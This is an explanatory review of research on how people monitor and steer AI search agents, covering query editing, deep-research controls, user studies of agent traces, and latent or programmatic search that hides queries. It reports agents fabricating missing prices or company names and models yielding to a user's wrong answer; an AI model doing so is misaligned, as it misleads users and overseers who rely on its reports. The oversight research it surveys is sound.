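Nemotron had trouble even when the passage was in its context. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it ran out of rounds and gave no answer. When it answered in the required format, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Its main problem in these runs was failing to stop searching, which a better query would not have fixed.

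Another experiment in the same paper shows that an agent can have the evidence and still answer incorrectly. The researchers gave four models passages containing the answer, with no search tool, and kept the passages the same while varying the earlier conversation. They ran 26,665 tests on 709 questions. With no earlier claim, Nemotron answered 73.2% of its questions correctly. Its accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation contained its own wrong answer, stated confidently as "The answer is...", and 32.9 points lower when a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation.

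The other three models lost two points or less when given the confident statement. gpt-oss lost 12.6 points when the user insisted, although it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. So not every model shares Nemotron's weakness. But if a conversation already contains a wrong answer, it seems sensible to start a new one before trying better queries.

So editing a query controls what the agent looks for. It doesn't control which results the agent reads, or whether it believes them.

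### Other places to step in

A person can also change other parts of a run. Each change settles one thing and leaves others to the model.

| What the person changes | What this settles | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| One query | The next search | What to read, what to believe, and where to search after that |
| A thought | What the model reads before its next step | Whether to follow it |
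| The breakdown of the question | The sub-questions | How to search for and answer each one |
| Limits on sites or dates | Which documents any later search can return | What to search for within the limits |
| The documents | The text in the context | Whether to believe it and when to stop |

The best-known example of a person editing an agent's thoughts is from the ReAct paper (Yao et al., 2022). An agent failed a household task in a text-based game, then completed it after a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another. Editing two thoughts is much less work than typing dozens of commands, but this was a single example and involved no web search. Editing a thought may also leave the answer unchanged, as it usually did when Khanzadeh reversed an agent's first thought on general-knowledge and science questions.

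A person can change how a question is broken down. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?* (2022), Patel, Mishra and colleagues asked people to rewrite hard questions as series of simpler ones, which improved GPT-3's results by 24% and those of a smaller model with a calculator by 29%. The models didn't have to search for documents. The gain would probably be smaller now, because today's models are much better at breaking up questions themselves. A person might still notice when an agent misunderstands the question. For example, GLM 5.1 decided that the state could be outside the United States, and correcting this at the start would be easier than fixing each query about Uttarakhand.

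People can also send the agent a new instruction while it works, without editing its text. Thakur, Liao and colleagues (2026) found in *SteerSearch* that agents trained on fixed questions often follow such an instruction in their searches but not in their answers. Suppose an agent has found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user now asks how many countries the team has played in. The agent might look this up and still answer with the team's name. Someone reading only the queries would think the agent had followed the instruction.

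Thakur and colleagues turned multi-hop questions into series of messages like this and scored only the last answer. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Search-R1's method got 11.1% right. The same model got 31.3% after training on runs with interruptions. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 36.6% and 44.6%. However, the interruptions may not have been the main difficulty, because the models trained with Search-R1's method did not score much differently when they received all the questions at the start (16.5% and 34.3%).

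If a person restricts an agent to one website or a range of dates, the software can remove all other pages from the results, whatever the query says. This works with a dense retriever too, because the software applies the limit separately from the vector comparison. The limit also applies to every later search, so the agent can't undo it by rewriting its query. But it may also remove the page the agent needs, for instance because the page has the wrong date. If the agent doesn't know about the limit, it may conclude that no such page exists. Measurements of how well such limits steer search agents are hard to find.

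The strongest evidence supports giving the agent the right text. Besides the experiments with Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tested agents whose software extracts passages from the pages they retrieve. In runs where the software had left out an important passage, the researchers restored it and let the agent continue, without changing the query or the retrieved pages. In 19 tasks where the passage had been missing entirely, success rose from 57.9% to 84.2% and the average number of later searches fell from 11.05 to 2.84. In another group of 11 tasks, the number of searches fell but the success rate stayed at 72.7%.

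However, the person has to find the passage first, and may then no longer need the agent to answer the question. This help is more useful when the passage resolves only one step of a long task, or when the right page is already in the results but the agent hasn't opened it.

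## Do people use visible queries to catch errors and steer?

A person can fix a query or supply a missing passage only after noticing that something is wrong. A glance may be enough when the log contains two searches. When an agent runs for 20 minutes, noticing a problem depends on what the interface shows and whether anyone is still looking at it.

### What current products show

OpenAI and Google both offer "deep research", in which a search agent reads many sources and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, ChatGPT first proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. The user can then follow the agent's progress and interrupt it at any time to change its focus or sources. The user can also limit the research to certain websites. The finished report includes a history of the agent's activity.

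Controls that work during a run are fairly new. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-5.2 and real-time controls* reports that users had often complained that they couldn't change a request once research had started. An update in February 2026 let them do so. OpenAI's training page *Deep research* now advises people to watch the running plan and interrupt to clarify the request, narrow its scope or add sources.

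The help page lists the controls available during a run, and editing a search query isn't one of them. Someone who sees ChatGPT searching for the Spanish Armada has to stop it and explain the mistake in a message. ChatGPT then decides what to search for next.

Gemini users can also choose sources and edit a plan before the research starts. According to Google's help page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* (January 2026), a report usually takes five to ten minutes, and users can leave the chat while they wait. The page doesn't describe a way to change the research during that time. Users who stay can watch a panel, which Google introduced in 2025, that shows the model's findings so far and its planned next steps.

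When a Gemini model searches the web through Google's programming interface, the response gives software developers a list of the queries it used. Google describes this list as useful for "debugging and understanding the model's reasoning process". It should certainly help with debugging, since it records what the model searched for. Whether it explains the model's reasoning depends on the same assumptions as GoldEn Retriever's 2019 claim to interpretability. The response also links sentences in the answer to web pages. In Google's example, the entry for each page includes an address and a title but not the query that found the page, so a developer would have to work that out.

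Both products therefore ask for a person's input mainly on the plan. This is sensible because a plan is short, while a run can contain dozens of queries. But in interviews reported in *Atlas* (2026), 12 researchers and engineers who use coding agents for research, in runs that can last 19 hours or more, said their written plans didn't fully specify the choices the agents went on to make. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes evidence that experienced developers nevertheless treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Someone might approve the plan "identify the author of *Armada*, then look up the author's novels" and reasonably think the matter settled, but the agent could follow that plan exactly and still look up the wrong author, Garrett Mattingly.

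### Research systems built for intervention

Several research systems give people more control during a run. *ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) describes an agent that writes its plan in a document the user can edit while it works. The user can also pause the run, change the plan or any other file, and let the agent continue. The interface shows search results as they arrive, and the user can accept a result, reject it, or ask the agent to explore it further. Control over results could be more useful than control over queries for agents like Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, which often failed to open the right page even when it was ranked first.

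Yang and Weng tested ResearStudio on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose AI assistants, and it scored about as well as the leading agents of the time. No person intervened in any of the test runs, so the results don't support their claim that collaboration improves an agent's capability. The scores show only that adding these controls doesn't prevent an agent from doing well on its own. In their limitations section, Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured the benefit of human intervention. They add that the user needs enough expertise to spot subtle errors, and that watching continuously can be tiring.

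Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) began *InterDeepResearch* by having eight frequent users of deep research systems each run a task of their own and say aloud when they would want to step in. One complained about OpenAI's product of the time: "I don't know what specific content it's searching for or reading". Another had noticed research going off course and could "only watch helplessly". All eight wanted to be able to redirect the agent as it worked. These comments are good evidence that some users want to see the actual queries, though frequent users are probably more curious about the queries than most people.

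Pan and colleagues built a system that shows a run in three linked views. The first is a chat in which the agent explains each step. The second is a graph with a box for every search, page and note, and lines showing which steps used information from which others. The third contains the full text of whatever the agent found or wrote. A user can select a sentence and ask where it came from, and another language model then searches the earlier material for supporting evidence. As with citations, the agent may not have relied on the evidence that this model finds.

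Pan and colleagues illustrate the controls with a recruiter who wants to find Chinese founders among a group of new companies. The recruiter sees that the agent is searching haphazardly, stops it, and tells it to find a complete list of the companies first. Later, the agent keeps reporting that company pages don't exist. The recruiter compares the company names with the list, finds that the agent invented some of them, and tells it to follow the list. The recruiter notices the first problem partly from the searches and the second from the error messages, and responds to both without editing a query.

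In the user study, 15 frequent users of deep research systems each chose a task, such as finding games that use AI as a central part of play, and then explored a question of their own. They gave the system an average of 4.8 out of 5 for making the agent's process clear, 4.4 for letting them steer it, and 4.5 for the quality of the results. But they used only this system in the study and compared it with others from memory. The ratings also don't measure whether participants caught more mistakes. Two participants said the graph made them much more confident, which is good only if the results were reliable enough to justify that confidence.

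Some users wanted to do more than send messages. One asked for a way to delete parts of the agent's context, and another wanted to edit earlier information directly. These abilities could help when a person corrects one query but the agent's mistaken thought remains.

*Carnot* (Russo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for answering questions about a company's own files. It turns a question into a plan of separate operations and shows each one in its own cell of a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The user can inspect the plan before anything runs, then run it one step at a time. In the paper's example, an analyst asks about complaints in product reviews and finds that a filter checks only the star ratings, not what customers wrote. The analyst edits the filter's instructions, and Carnot reruns the work from that point, reusing the earlier results.

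An edit in Carnot is probably easier to follow than an edit to a search agent's query because the user can already see which operations come next. Russo and colleagues present Carnot as a demonstration, so the example shows what an analyst could do, not how often analysts would notice a bad filter.

Another approach is to keep the old run and branch off from it. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which lets people copy a coding agent's run up to a chosen step and continue it differently. One user found in a failed run that the agent had finished its investigation but couldn't save the results. The fix was to give it permission to write files. A similar tool for search agents would let a person try a new query without losing the original run, then compare the two branches to see whether the edit made any difference.

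### Which decisions do people want to make?

*DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) collected 8,103 choices from 19 computer science researchers over five weeks. Each researcher picked about 50 questions that people had asked a real deep research system. For each question, a language model proposed up to eight "actions", such as adding a section on datasets or explaining concepts with analogies. The researchers ticked the ones they wanted, then judged whether the finished report had carried them out.

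The researchers most often accepted actions that would make a report easier to understand. They accepted summaries of key points 80% of the time and comparisons 77% of the time, but links to other fields only 49% of the time. Their most common reason for rejecting an action was that it narrowed the scope too much. One researcher turned down a proposal to focus on a particular kind of evidence because "I would like to keep the search broad". Others rejected actions for going beyond what they needed.

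Balepur and colleagues then tested whether language models could predict these choices. They scored the predictions with an F1 score that weights accepted and rejected actions equally, so random guessing scores about 0.5. The table shows results for GPT-5.

| What GPT-5 received | F1 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 choices from all the researchers | 0.614 |
| Five rules the researcher had written about an ideal system | 0.603 |
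| The researcher's own past choices | 0.683 |
| Random guessing, for comparison | 0.497 |

The researchers' past choices were a better guide than their own descriptions of what they wanted. Even with past choices, the predictions were far from reliable, though they may be close to the best possible for some people. Five months later, 18 of the researchers went through four of their questions again. Their new choices predicted their old ones with an F1 of 0.672, about the same as GPT-5's 0.664 on those questions. Individual scores ranged from 0.434 to 0.945, so some researchers were much more consistent than others.

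People often had a reason for changing their minds. One researcher first asked for a definition of fall detection because it suited the intended audience, but didn't need one when later reading the report for personal use. An agent can't infer from the question whom the report is for, so it makes sense to let people choose, even if models get much better at guessing.

These results are about the content and style of a report, and the researchers could not edit search queries. Their concern about scope suggests they would care about some queries, since a narrow query can leave out material they wanted. But ticking a proposed action is easier than spotting a poor query and thinking of a better one. A system could make queries similarly easy to control by offering two or three interpretations of an ambiguous search. For example, a user could quickly choose between "*Armada*, the novel" and "the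 Spanish Armada of 1588".

### Do people keep watching?

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people who use agents daily for programming, research, design and other work. Ten said they often watched an agent to catch errors or wrong assumptions. Eleven said they switched to other work while waiting, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. Most therefore did both at different times.

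Watching sometimes helped, as when one person saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it. More often, people found the agent's running log hard to follow. One person with no technical background said, "I don't know what it's doing," and admitted to basically trusting it. Search queries are probably easier to read than a coding agent's log, but they don't help users who are doing something else, such as answering email, when the queries appear.

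Pu and colleagues built an assistant called Sidecar to make waiting for an agent more useful. It sits next to the agent's chat and picks out decisions the agent has made without instructions from the user. It also suggests ideas to explore and answers questions, but can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people each completed one task with Sidecar and one without; half made short videos and half built small web applications.

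| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits during which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (median, out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (median, out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Mental demand (median, out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six participants noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. One realized partway through that the agent was building a different game from the one they wanted, and stepped in. In the session without Sidecar, the same person had understood what the agent was doing only when the finished interface appeared. This is encouraging, but Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether people made better videos or applications. Five participants also said they paid attention partly because of the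 novelty.

People differed in which decisions they wanted to see. A designer who couldn't code didn't find a note about the agent's algorithm useful and would rather have known where it got the spacing and font. The same probably applies to queries. A librarian might want to see every search term, while someone planning a holiday may care only about which sites the agent used.

### Do people find more mistakes, or just feel more confident?

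Showing people more of an agent's work could help them notice mistakes, or it could reassure them without good reason. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser. Its interface displays a trace, a record of the agent's plan and actions with screenshots of the pages it visited. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

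In the first, people gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it".

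The second study compared three ways to summarize a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Participants used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But their explanations suggest that the design mattered too. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a page, and a flowchart makes this kind of mistake hard to see.

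For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a checklist to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant evidence. They compared this with the original trace.

| | Original trace | Trace with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time taken when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

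People found errors faster with the checklist, but their accuracy differed by only two judgements out of 48. Their confidence rose most when they were wrong. A likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's own account. If the trace falsely recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green check mark next to it.

The last study shows that making a trace easier to use can increase trust more than accuracy. It doesn't show whether having a trace is better than having none, because every participant had the full trace. Many participants also redid the task in their own browsers, which may have reduced the differences in results. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

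Other studies have found similar shortcuts. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes interviews with 17 developers who mostly spot-checked their agents' work and relied on rules of thumb. It also cites a comparison of ways to supervise agents that use computers, in which the choice of method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than their ability to correct them.

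Showing people what the agent could have done instead has produced a more positive result. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington gave 48 people AI-generated analyses of questions such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. Reasonable analyses of this question can differ, for example in the factors they take into account, and their results range from negative to positive. Each participant saw a single analysis for one question and either three or nine for another. The single analysis always had an extreme result.

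Participants estimated the answer before and after seeing the analyses. The researchers then calculated how far the estimate had moved toward the extreme result:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{displayed result} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A person who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. The average weight was 0.28 lower when people saw several analyses, so they deferred much less to the extreme result. Their estimates also ended up closer to the middle of the range. They took about 138 seconds longer and reported more mental effort. Seeing nine analyses instead of three didn't clearly help more.

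The extreme results probably made the benefit look larger than it would be with a typical analysis. Although people's estimates changed, the range of answers they considered plausible hardly widened. But when asked what they would try next, few participants suggested a different analysis on their own, which supports showing them alternatives.

None of these experiments tested whether people can use visible queries to spot a wrong answer. People saw whole traces or summaries in the Magentic-UI studies, alternative analyses in the Washington study, and individual decisions in Sidecar. The researchers in DRACULA chose changes to a report. The trivia players in *Cheater's Bowl* did see actual queries, but that study didn't test whether the queries helped them catch errors.

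Queries probably help more with some mistakes than with others. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, distinguishes silent failures, which people find only if they decide to check, from visible ones, which make it obvious that the agent needs help. A query can make a silent failure visible if it contains a wrong name, as the search about Brazil did with "Olusegun Obasanjo".

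In the aquarium task, the agent's mistakes involved details it had left out or filled in. Washington residents pay a different price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere. A query such as "Seattle Aquarium ticket prices" would look sensible in the log, and a reader would have to think of residency to notice that the agent hadn't searched for it. The estimated child's price wouldn't appear in the queries either, because the agent made it up after the search had failed.

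## What is lost when the query becomes a vector or a program?

A person can correct an agent's query only if the agent writes one. Some newer agents search with a vector and write no text query. Others write a short program that combines several searches with steps that filter and sort the results.

One reason to give up text queries is speed, since a language model writes a query one token at a time and each token takes another pass through the network. Another is training. A vector can change by tiny amounts, so training software can calculate how each of its numbers affects the ranking and adjust the language model accordingly. This is harder with a text query because it is a series of separate word choices, and nobody can change "Armada" slightly to see whether the results improve. Some researchers also argue that words are bad at describing certain things, such as a football club's emblem.

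### An early system that searched with vectors

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Answering Complex Open-Domain Questions with Multi-Hop Dense Retrieval*, introduced a system called MDR. In round $t$, it searches with the vector

$$\mathbf{q}_t = g(q, p_1, \ldots, p_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $p_1$ to $p_{t-1}$ are the passages it has retrieved so far, and $g$ is a neural network that reads them all as one text. For the Armada question, MDR would first search with a vector for the question alone. Once it had the novel's page, it would search with a vector for the question and that page together. At no point would it write "Ernest Cline". A reader can see everything the network read, but not which words mattered.

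When MDR retrieved ten passages per question, it found both gold documents for 77.5% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 61.01% for GoldEn Retriever. MDR also had a much stronger pretrained network, so this difference doesn't show that vectors make better queries than words.

Xiong and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which they searched with human-written sub-questions for 100 questions that link two pages. For "Mick Carter is the landlord of a public house located at what address?", the first sub-question asks for the pub, and the second asks for the address of The Queen Victoria, with the pub's name already filled in. Even with this help, the sub-questions did about as well as MDR. They found both gold documents in the top two for 50.0% of questions, against 54.9% for MDR, and in the top ten for 64.7%, against 63.7%.

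Xiong and colleagues suggest that splitting a question can remove a clue that the other search needs. But the sub-questions went to a different dense retriever, and the gaps in accuracy are small for a sample of only 100 questions. The result also means that readable sub-questions reduce accuracy only slightly, though someone had to supply the pub's name.

MDR matched the best published system of the time while running ten times faster. It was faster because the other system called a large network hundreds of times per question, not because MDR avoided text queries.

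### How LatentRAG searches without writing

Zheng and Worring (2026), in *LatentRAG*, apply the same idea to a search agent. Their system replaces both the thoughts and the queries with hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes internally at each position in its text. A run works like this:

1. The software adds four placeholder tokens after the question. The model processes them all at once, and their hidden states take the place of a written thought.
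2. From the last of these hidden states, the model chooses whether to search or answer.
3. If it chooses to search, the software adds 16 more placeholders. Their hidden states take the place of a written query.
4. A small network converts these 16 vectors into input for a dense retriever, which combines them into one search vector and returns the three closest documents.
5. The documents go into the context as ordinary text, and the model starts again. After at most four searches, it writes its answer in words.

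The system learns from Search-R1. Zheng and Worring collected Search-R1 runs that ended in a right answer and replaced the thoughts and queries with placeholders. An unchanged copy of the retriever then scored a set of documents against each of Search-R1's original queries. Training pushes LatentRAG's search vector toward the same scores by reducing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

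Here $p_i$ is document $i$'s share of the total score for the text query, and $r_i$ is its share for LatentRAG's vector. The sum is zero when the two shares are equal for every document. Every step from the hidden states to the scores is continuous, so this signal can adjust the language model as well as the retriever.

The table shows averages over seven datasets with the default retriever. Both agents have 7 billion parameters.

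| | Exact match | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 42.47% | 5,372 ms |
| Search-R1 with faster serving software | – | 1,506 ms |
| LatentRAG | 43.46% | 593 ms |
| LatentRAG, with its thoughts and queries turned back into words | 43.46% | 1,970 ms |

LatentRAG is about as accurate as its teacher and nine times faster. With four other retrievers, its accuracy ranged from 4.0% below to 1.8% above Search-R1's in relative terms. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version for longer tasks also slightly outperformed a text-based agent trained on the same runs. Both took about 29 steps per question, and people most need a log on tasks that long.

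LatentRAG's speed advantage is smaller than it first looks. Zheng and Worring ran it without serving software because existing packages don't support its kind of search. Search-R1 can use such software, and then takes about 1.5 seconds. That is faster than LatentRAG when LatentRAG also has to produce readable text, although LatentRAG may catch up once someone adapts the software.

Most of the time saved comes from not writing out thoughts. Search-R1 spent an average of 4,021 ms per question writing thoughts and only 803 ms writing queries. An agent with hidden thoughts and written queries could in principle keep most of the speedup and still let a person read and edit the queries, though Zheng and Worring don't test that combination.

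### Does decoding bring the query back?

LatentRAG can turn its hidden states back into words. The language model receives the 16 vectors for a query and writes a text version. Zheng and Worring present this as a way to make the system more transparent. But the search and the text are two separate outputs of the same vectors:

hidden states → search vector → documents

hidden states → decoded text

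The decoded text does not affect which documents are retrieved, so editing it changes nothing. For an edit to affect the search, the software would have to encode the new text with the retriever and search with the resulting vector. This should be possible, since the retriever began as an ordinary text retriever. However, the hidden states for the old query would stay in the agent's context and could still influence its next step.

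Timing is another problem for anyone who wants to intervene in a search. Decoding is relatively fast because the software can decode all the steps of a run at once, but only after the run ends. Showing each query during the search would lose some of this speed.

It is also unclear how well the decoded text describes the search. Training teaches the decoder to reproduce the query that Search-R1 wrote at the same point, but doesn't check whether the decoded text would retrieve the same documents as LatentRAG's vector. LatentRAG found only 59.41% of the documents that Search-R1 found, so it can't be assumed to run the same searches faster. That figure doesn't measure the decoder's accuracy, because LatentRAG's vector may represent a different search that the decoded text describes correctly. Different documents can also contain the same facts, and the two agents found text containing the answer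 about equally often.

A simple, direct test would be to encode each decoded query as ordinary text, run the search, and count how many of the same documents come back. Zheng and Worring don't report such a test. Their appendix has only a handful of example runs, and some of these give reason for doubt.

One question asks whether the film *The Beginning or the End* came out before *Hold Back the Night*. Search-R1 searched for the first title and got a page about a 1971 book called *The Beginning Was the End*. LatentRAG's decoded query has the same words, apart from one capital letter, but its search found the right film, perhaps because its vector also carried the fact that the question was about films. Someone who typed the decoded query into Search-R1's search engine would probably have got the book. Later in the same run, the decoded query names a different title, "The Beginning of the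 End", so a reader would think the agent had confused two films, but the search again returned the right page.

The decoder also gets names wrong in thoughts. When asked who led Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, the agent retrieved a page that names Sir John Chilcot, but the decoded thought calls him "Chilworth" and the final answer was "Chilcott". In another run, the dog Montmorency from *Three Men in a Boat* became "Montmorencie" in the thought and "Montmoreiras" in the answer. Zheng and Worring suggest that hidden states may be better for abstract ideas than for exact wording. That would be a serious weakness in a decoded query, because a name such as "Shirley Temple" is often the only new information for the reader. If the name is wrong, the reader can't tell whether the agent or the decoder made the mistake.

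There is a reasonable case for the decoder too. Removing the decoding objective from training lowered LatentRAG's exact match score from 43.46% to 40.61%. Training the model to turn its hidden states back into words seems to make those states more useful, which suggests that the words are related to them. But the objective covers thoughts as well as queries, and removing it lowered the share of successful searches only from 61.27% to 60.64%, so the benefit may have come mainly from the thoughts.

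Zheng and Worring also matched individual hidden states with the closest words in the model's vocabulary. In one run, the matches for the first search related to a book and those for the second to its author, William Goldman. So the hidden states contain recognizable content, at least in the two runs they show. This supports using decoded queries as hints about what an agent was looking for, but not as a record of its searches.

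### A written query that the retriever never reads

In *One Model Is Enough* (Jiang, 2026), the agent still writes its query in words. Normally, a separate model would then turn those words into a search vector. Jiang instead uses a small added network to produce the vector from the agent's hidden states as it wrote the query. Jiang argues that having another model start again from a few words is wasteful, because the agent has already read the whole conversation.

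This design is easier to misread than LatentRAG because its log looks normal. The log shows a query in plain language, but the retriever receives hidden states instead. Those states also reflect the rest of the conversation, so the same query could lead to different documents on another occasion. AgentIR has a similar problem, but its extra input is a written thought that a person can read.

An edit would again need an extra step, such as running the corrected words through the language model to get new hidden states. These would still carry traces of the conversation, so changing the query might not fully correct the search if the agent had misunderstood an earlier message.

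Jiang reports that the method keeps 97% of the usual retrieval quality on a set of conversational searches. This figure seems to come from a drop of 3.0 percentage points, from 63.7% to 60.7%, in how often the right document was in the top ten. The new rate is about 95% of the original. On a measure that gives more credit for a higher rank, the method kept only about 89%. The two methods both succeeded or both failed on 84.2% of the searches, but Jiang's counts for this comparison add up to all 2,189 searches in the dataset, so they seem to include conversations from the training set. Agreement on new conversations could be lower.

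In return, the time to produce a search vector fell from 43.5 ms to 2.0 ms. The agent still has to write the query, which takes much longer, so a person would hardly notice the difference. For most uses, the time saved seems a poor reason to disconnect the search from the words in the log.

### Are words a bottleneck?

The argument that words convey some content poorly is strongest for images. In *Subtraction Gets You More*, O and Lee (2026) study questions whose evidence is spread over text, tables and pictures. They argue that a text query reduces an image to a few keywords and loses details such as shapes and how things relate to each other.

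They also noticed that retrievers tend to get stuck on what they have already found. In one example, the system has a table about the Lancashire Senior Cup and several club emblems, and still needs the emblem of Bolton Wanderers. Adding the evidence it has to the query brings back more pages about the cup. Their method, GRAIL, does the opposite and subtracts that evidence:

$$q_{\text{gap}} = q - g\left(\frac{q \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\right)h$$

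Here $q$ is the question's vector, $h$ is a weighted sum of the vectors for the evidence already found, and $g$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to remove. Suppose a vector had only two numbers, one for the Lancashire Senior Cup and one for club emblems. If $q = (3, 4)$, $h = (1, 0)$ and $g = 0.5$, the new vector is $(1.5, 4)$. The search now leans toward emblems. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and few of them have such a clear meaning.)

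The table shows how often each method found the missing piece of evidence when the system already had the rest. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the text.

| What the system searched with | In first place | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The original question | 16.24% | 48.54% |
| A text query based on written reasoning, as in IRCoT | 13.42% | 36.21% |
| The question plus a written intermediate answer | 16.54% | 48.86% |
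| GRAIL | 17.55% | 47.50% |
| GRAIL or addition, depending on the question | 22.21% | 53.80% |

These results only weakly support the idea that language is the bottleneck. GRAIL alone did slightly worse in the top 20 than the best text method, and worse than the original question. Only the combined method was clearly ahead. The program that chooses between subtraction and addition learned from the same validation questions used in this table, so its scores may be too high.

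The failures of the text methods don't clearly come from describing images in words either. In the Bolton example, the language model checked Manchester City's record and stopped looking too soon. A stronger model might well have avoided this reasoning error. To test the argument properly, researchers would have to run the same system once with a picture's vector and once with a good description of the picture, then compare the results.

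Subtraction can also go wrong in ways that are hard to see. One question compares the urban areas of Pontarlier and Lons-le-Saunier, a city shown in a photograph. O and Lee found that subtracting the photograph also weakened the query's representation of the city, and the table row about Lons-le-Saunier ranked 91st. With a text query, it ranked 10th. The language model had built that query around the city it thought it recognized, and a person would want to check that identification.

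GRAIL can still be partly inspected. Its software could record which evidence it subtracted and how strongly, and a person could remove the photograph from that set and search again. This control would be cruder than typing a name, but it would affect the search directly.

### When the agent writes a program

A program keeps the words and adds to them. *Programmatic Search Agents* describes an agent, PSA, that writes short pieces of code with five operations: retrieve documents, filter them, rerank them, extract passages, and remove duplicates. The results stay in memory under names that later pieces of code can use. A simplified program for the Armada question might look like this:

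```
hits   = retrieve("Armada science fiction author")
books  = filter(hits, title contains "novel")
ranked = rerank(books)
notes  = extract(ranked, "Who wrote Armada?")
result = notes[:3]
```

An ordinary log would contain only the query in the first line, but here a reader can also see that the second line discards every page without "novel" in its title. Even if the search had found Ernest Cline's own page, the agent would never have read it. A person could delete that line and rerun the program. The edit is certain to change what happens because the computer runs the program itself, unlike LatentRAG's decoded text.

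These extra steps matter because a good query doesn't guarantee that the agent reads what the search found. The researchers traced 370 passages that supported the answers to BrowseComp-Plus questions. All had reached the last stage of an ordinary search pipeline, which picks passages to show the agent. It showed 41.4% of them immediately and another 15.9% after a later search. The agent never received the remaining 42.7%. Someone with only the list of queries and retrieved pages could not have known this.

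When the researchers restored such passages, success rose by 16.7 points in the 30 tasks where the agent had not yet received any supporting passage, though the margin of error was wide (3.3 to 33.3 points). In the other 25 tasks, where the agent already had some of the support, restoring more made no difference. Over all 55 tasks, the gain was 9.1 points, which could be due to chance. The result shows that the choice of passages can matter, but because the agent used ordinary queries, it does not show that writing programs solves the problem.

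In the main comparison, averaged over five language models, PSA answered 55.45% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. An agent that could write only queries got 47.90%, and one that used the same five operations as PSA through separate tool calls got 48.12%.

### What a reader can and can't see in a program

The queries inside a program are as informative as any others. In one run, the agent had to identify a First World War battle from clues about its commanders and casualties. The sixth piece of code contains a search with the word "Nek", so a reader could have seen this candidate well before the agent answered "Battle of the Nek" after the thirteenth piece.

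The next piece of code in that run contains no query. It takes the 20 results the agent had saved, keeps three with particular titles, and extracts two passages about the New Zealand commander Alexander Godley. This step gave the agent the evidence it needed about Godley's command, but a list of queries would omit it.

However, a program doesn't show why the agent chose its steps, and some of the steps are opaque. PSA's retriever is dense, and separate neural networks rerank the documents and pick the passages. The line with "Who wrote Armada?" shows what the agent asked for, but not which passages the extraction model left out. The omissions in the ordinary pipeline also happened at this stage. PSA can go back to a saved page with a different instruction, but only if the agent chooses to.

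The agent may also see less than it has saved. In the battle example, the sixth piece of code saved 20 results but showed the agent detailed notes on only four, each cut off after 1,200 characters. In a small test on 128 questions, showing the agent everything it had extracted didn't improve its answers, so developers have little reason to show it more.

Programs can also hide queries. A loop that searches for every name on a list can replace dozens of search strings with one instruction. This will probably become more common as companies adopt the approach. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* reports on the product that inspired PSA. In Perplexity's example, an agent looking for official information on 200 software vulnerabilities wrote a script that ran many searches in parallel, found the gaps in its results, and searched again.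 Perplexity says this used 85% fewer tokens than its standard system. Pinecone's *How queries work* describes another product in which the model writes Python to gather evidence.

Software can save every query a search program sends and what each filter removed, but this record doesn't make the code readable to someone who doesn't program. A trivia player can change the query "Spanish Armada" to "Armada novel", but may not realize that the second line of a five-line program is keeping Ernest Cline, who wrote *Armada*, out of the results.
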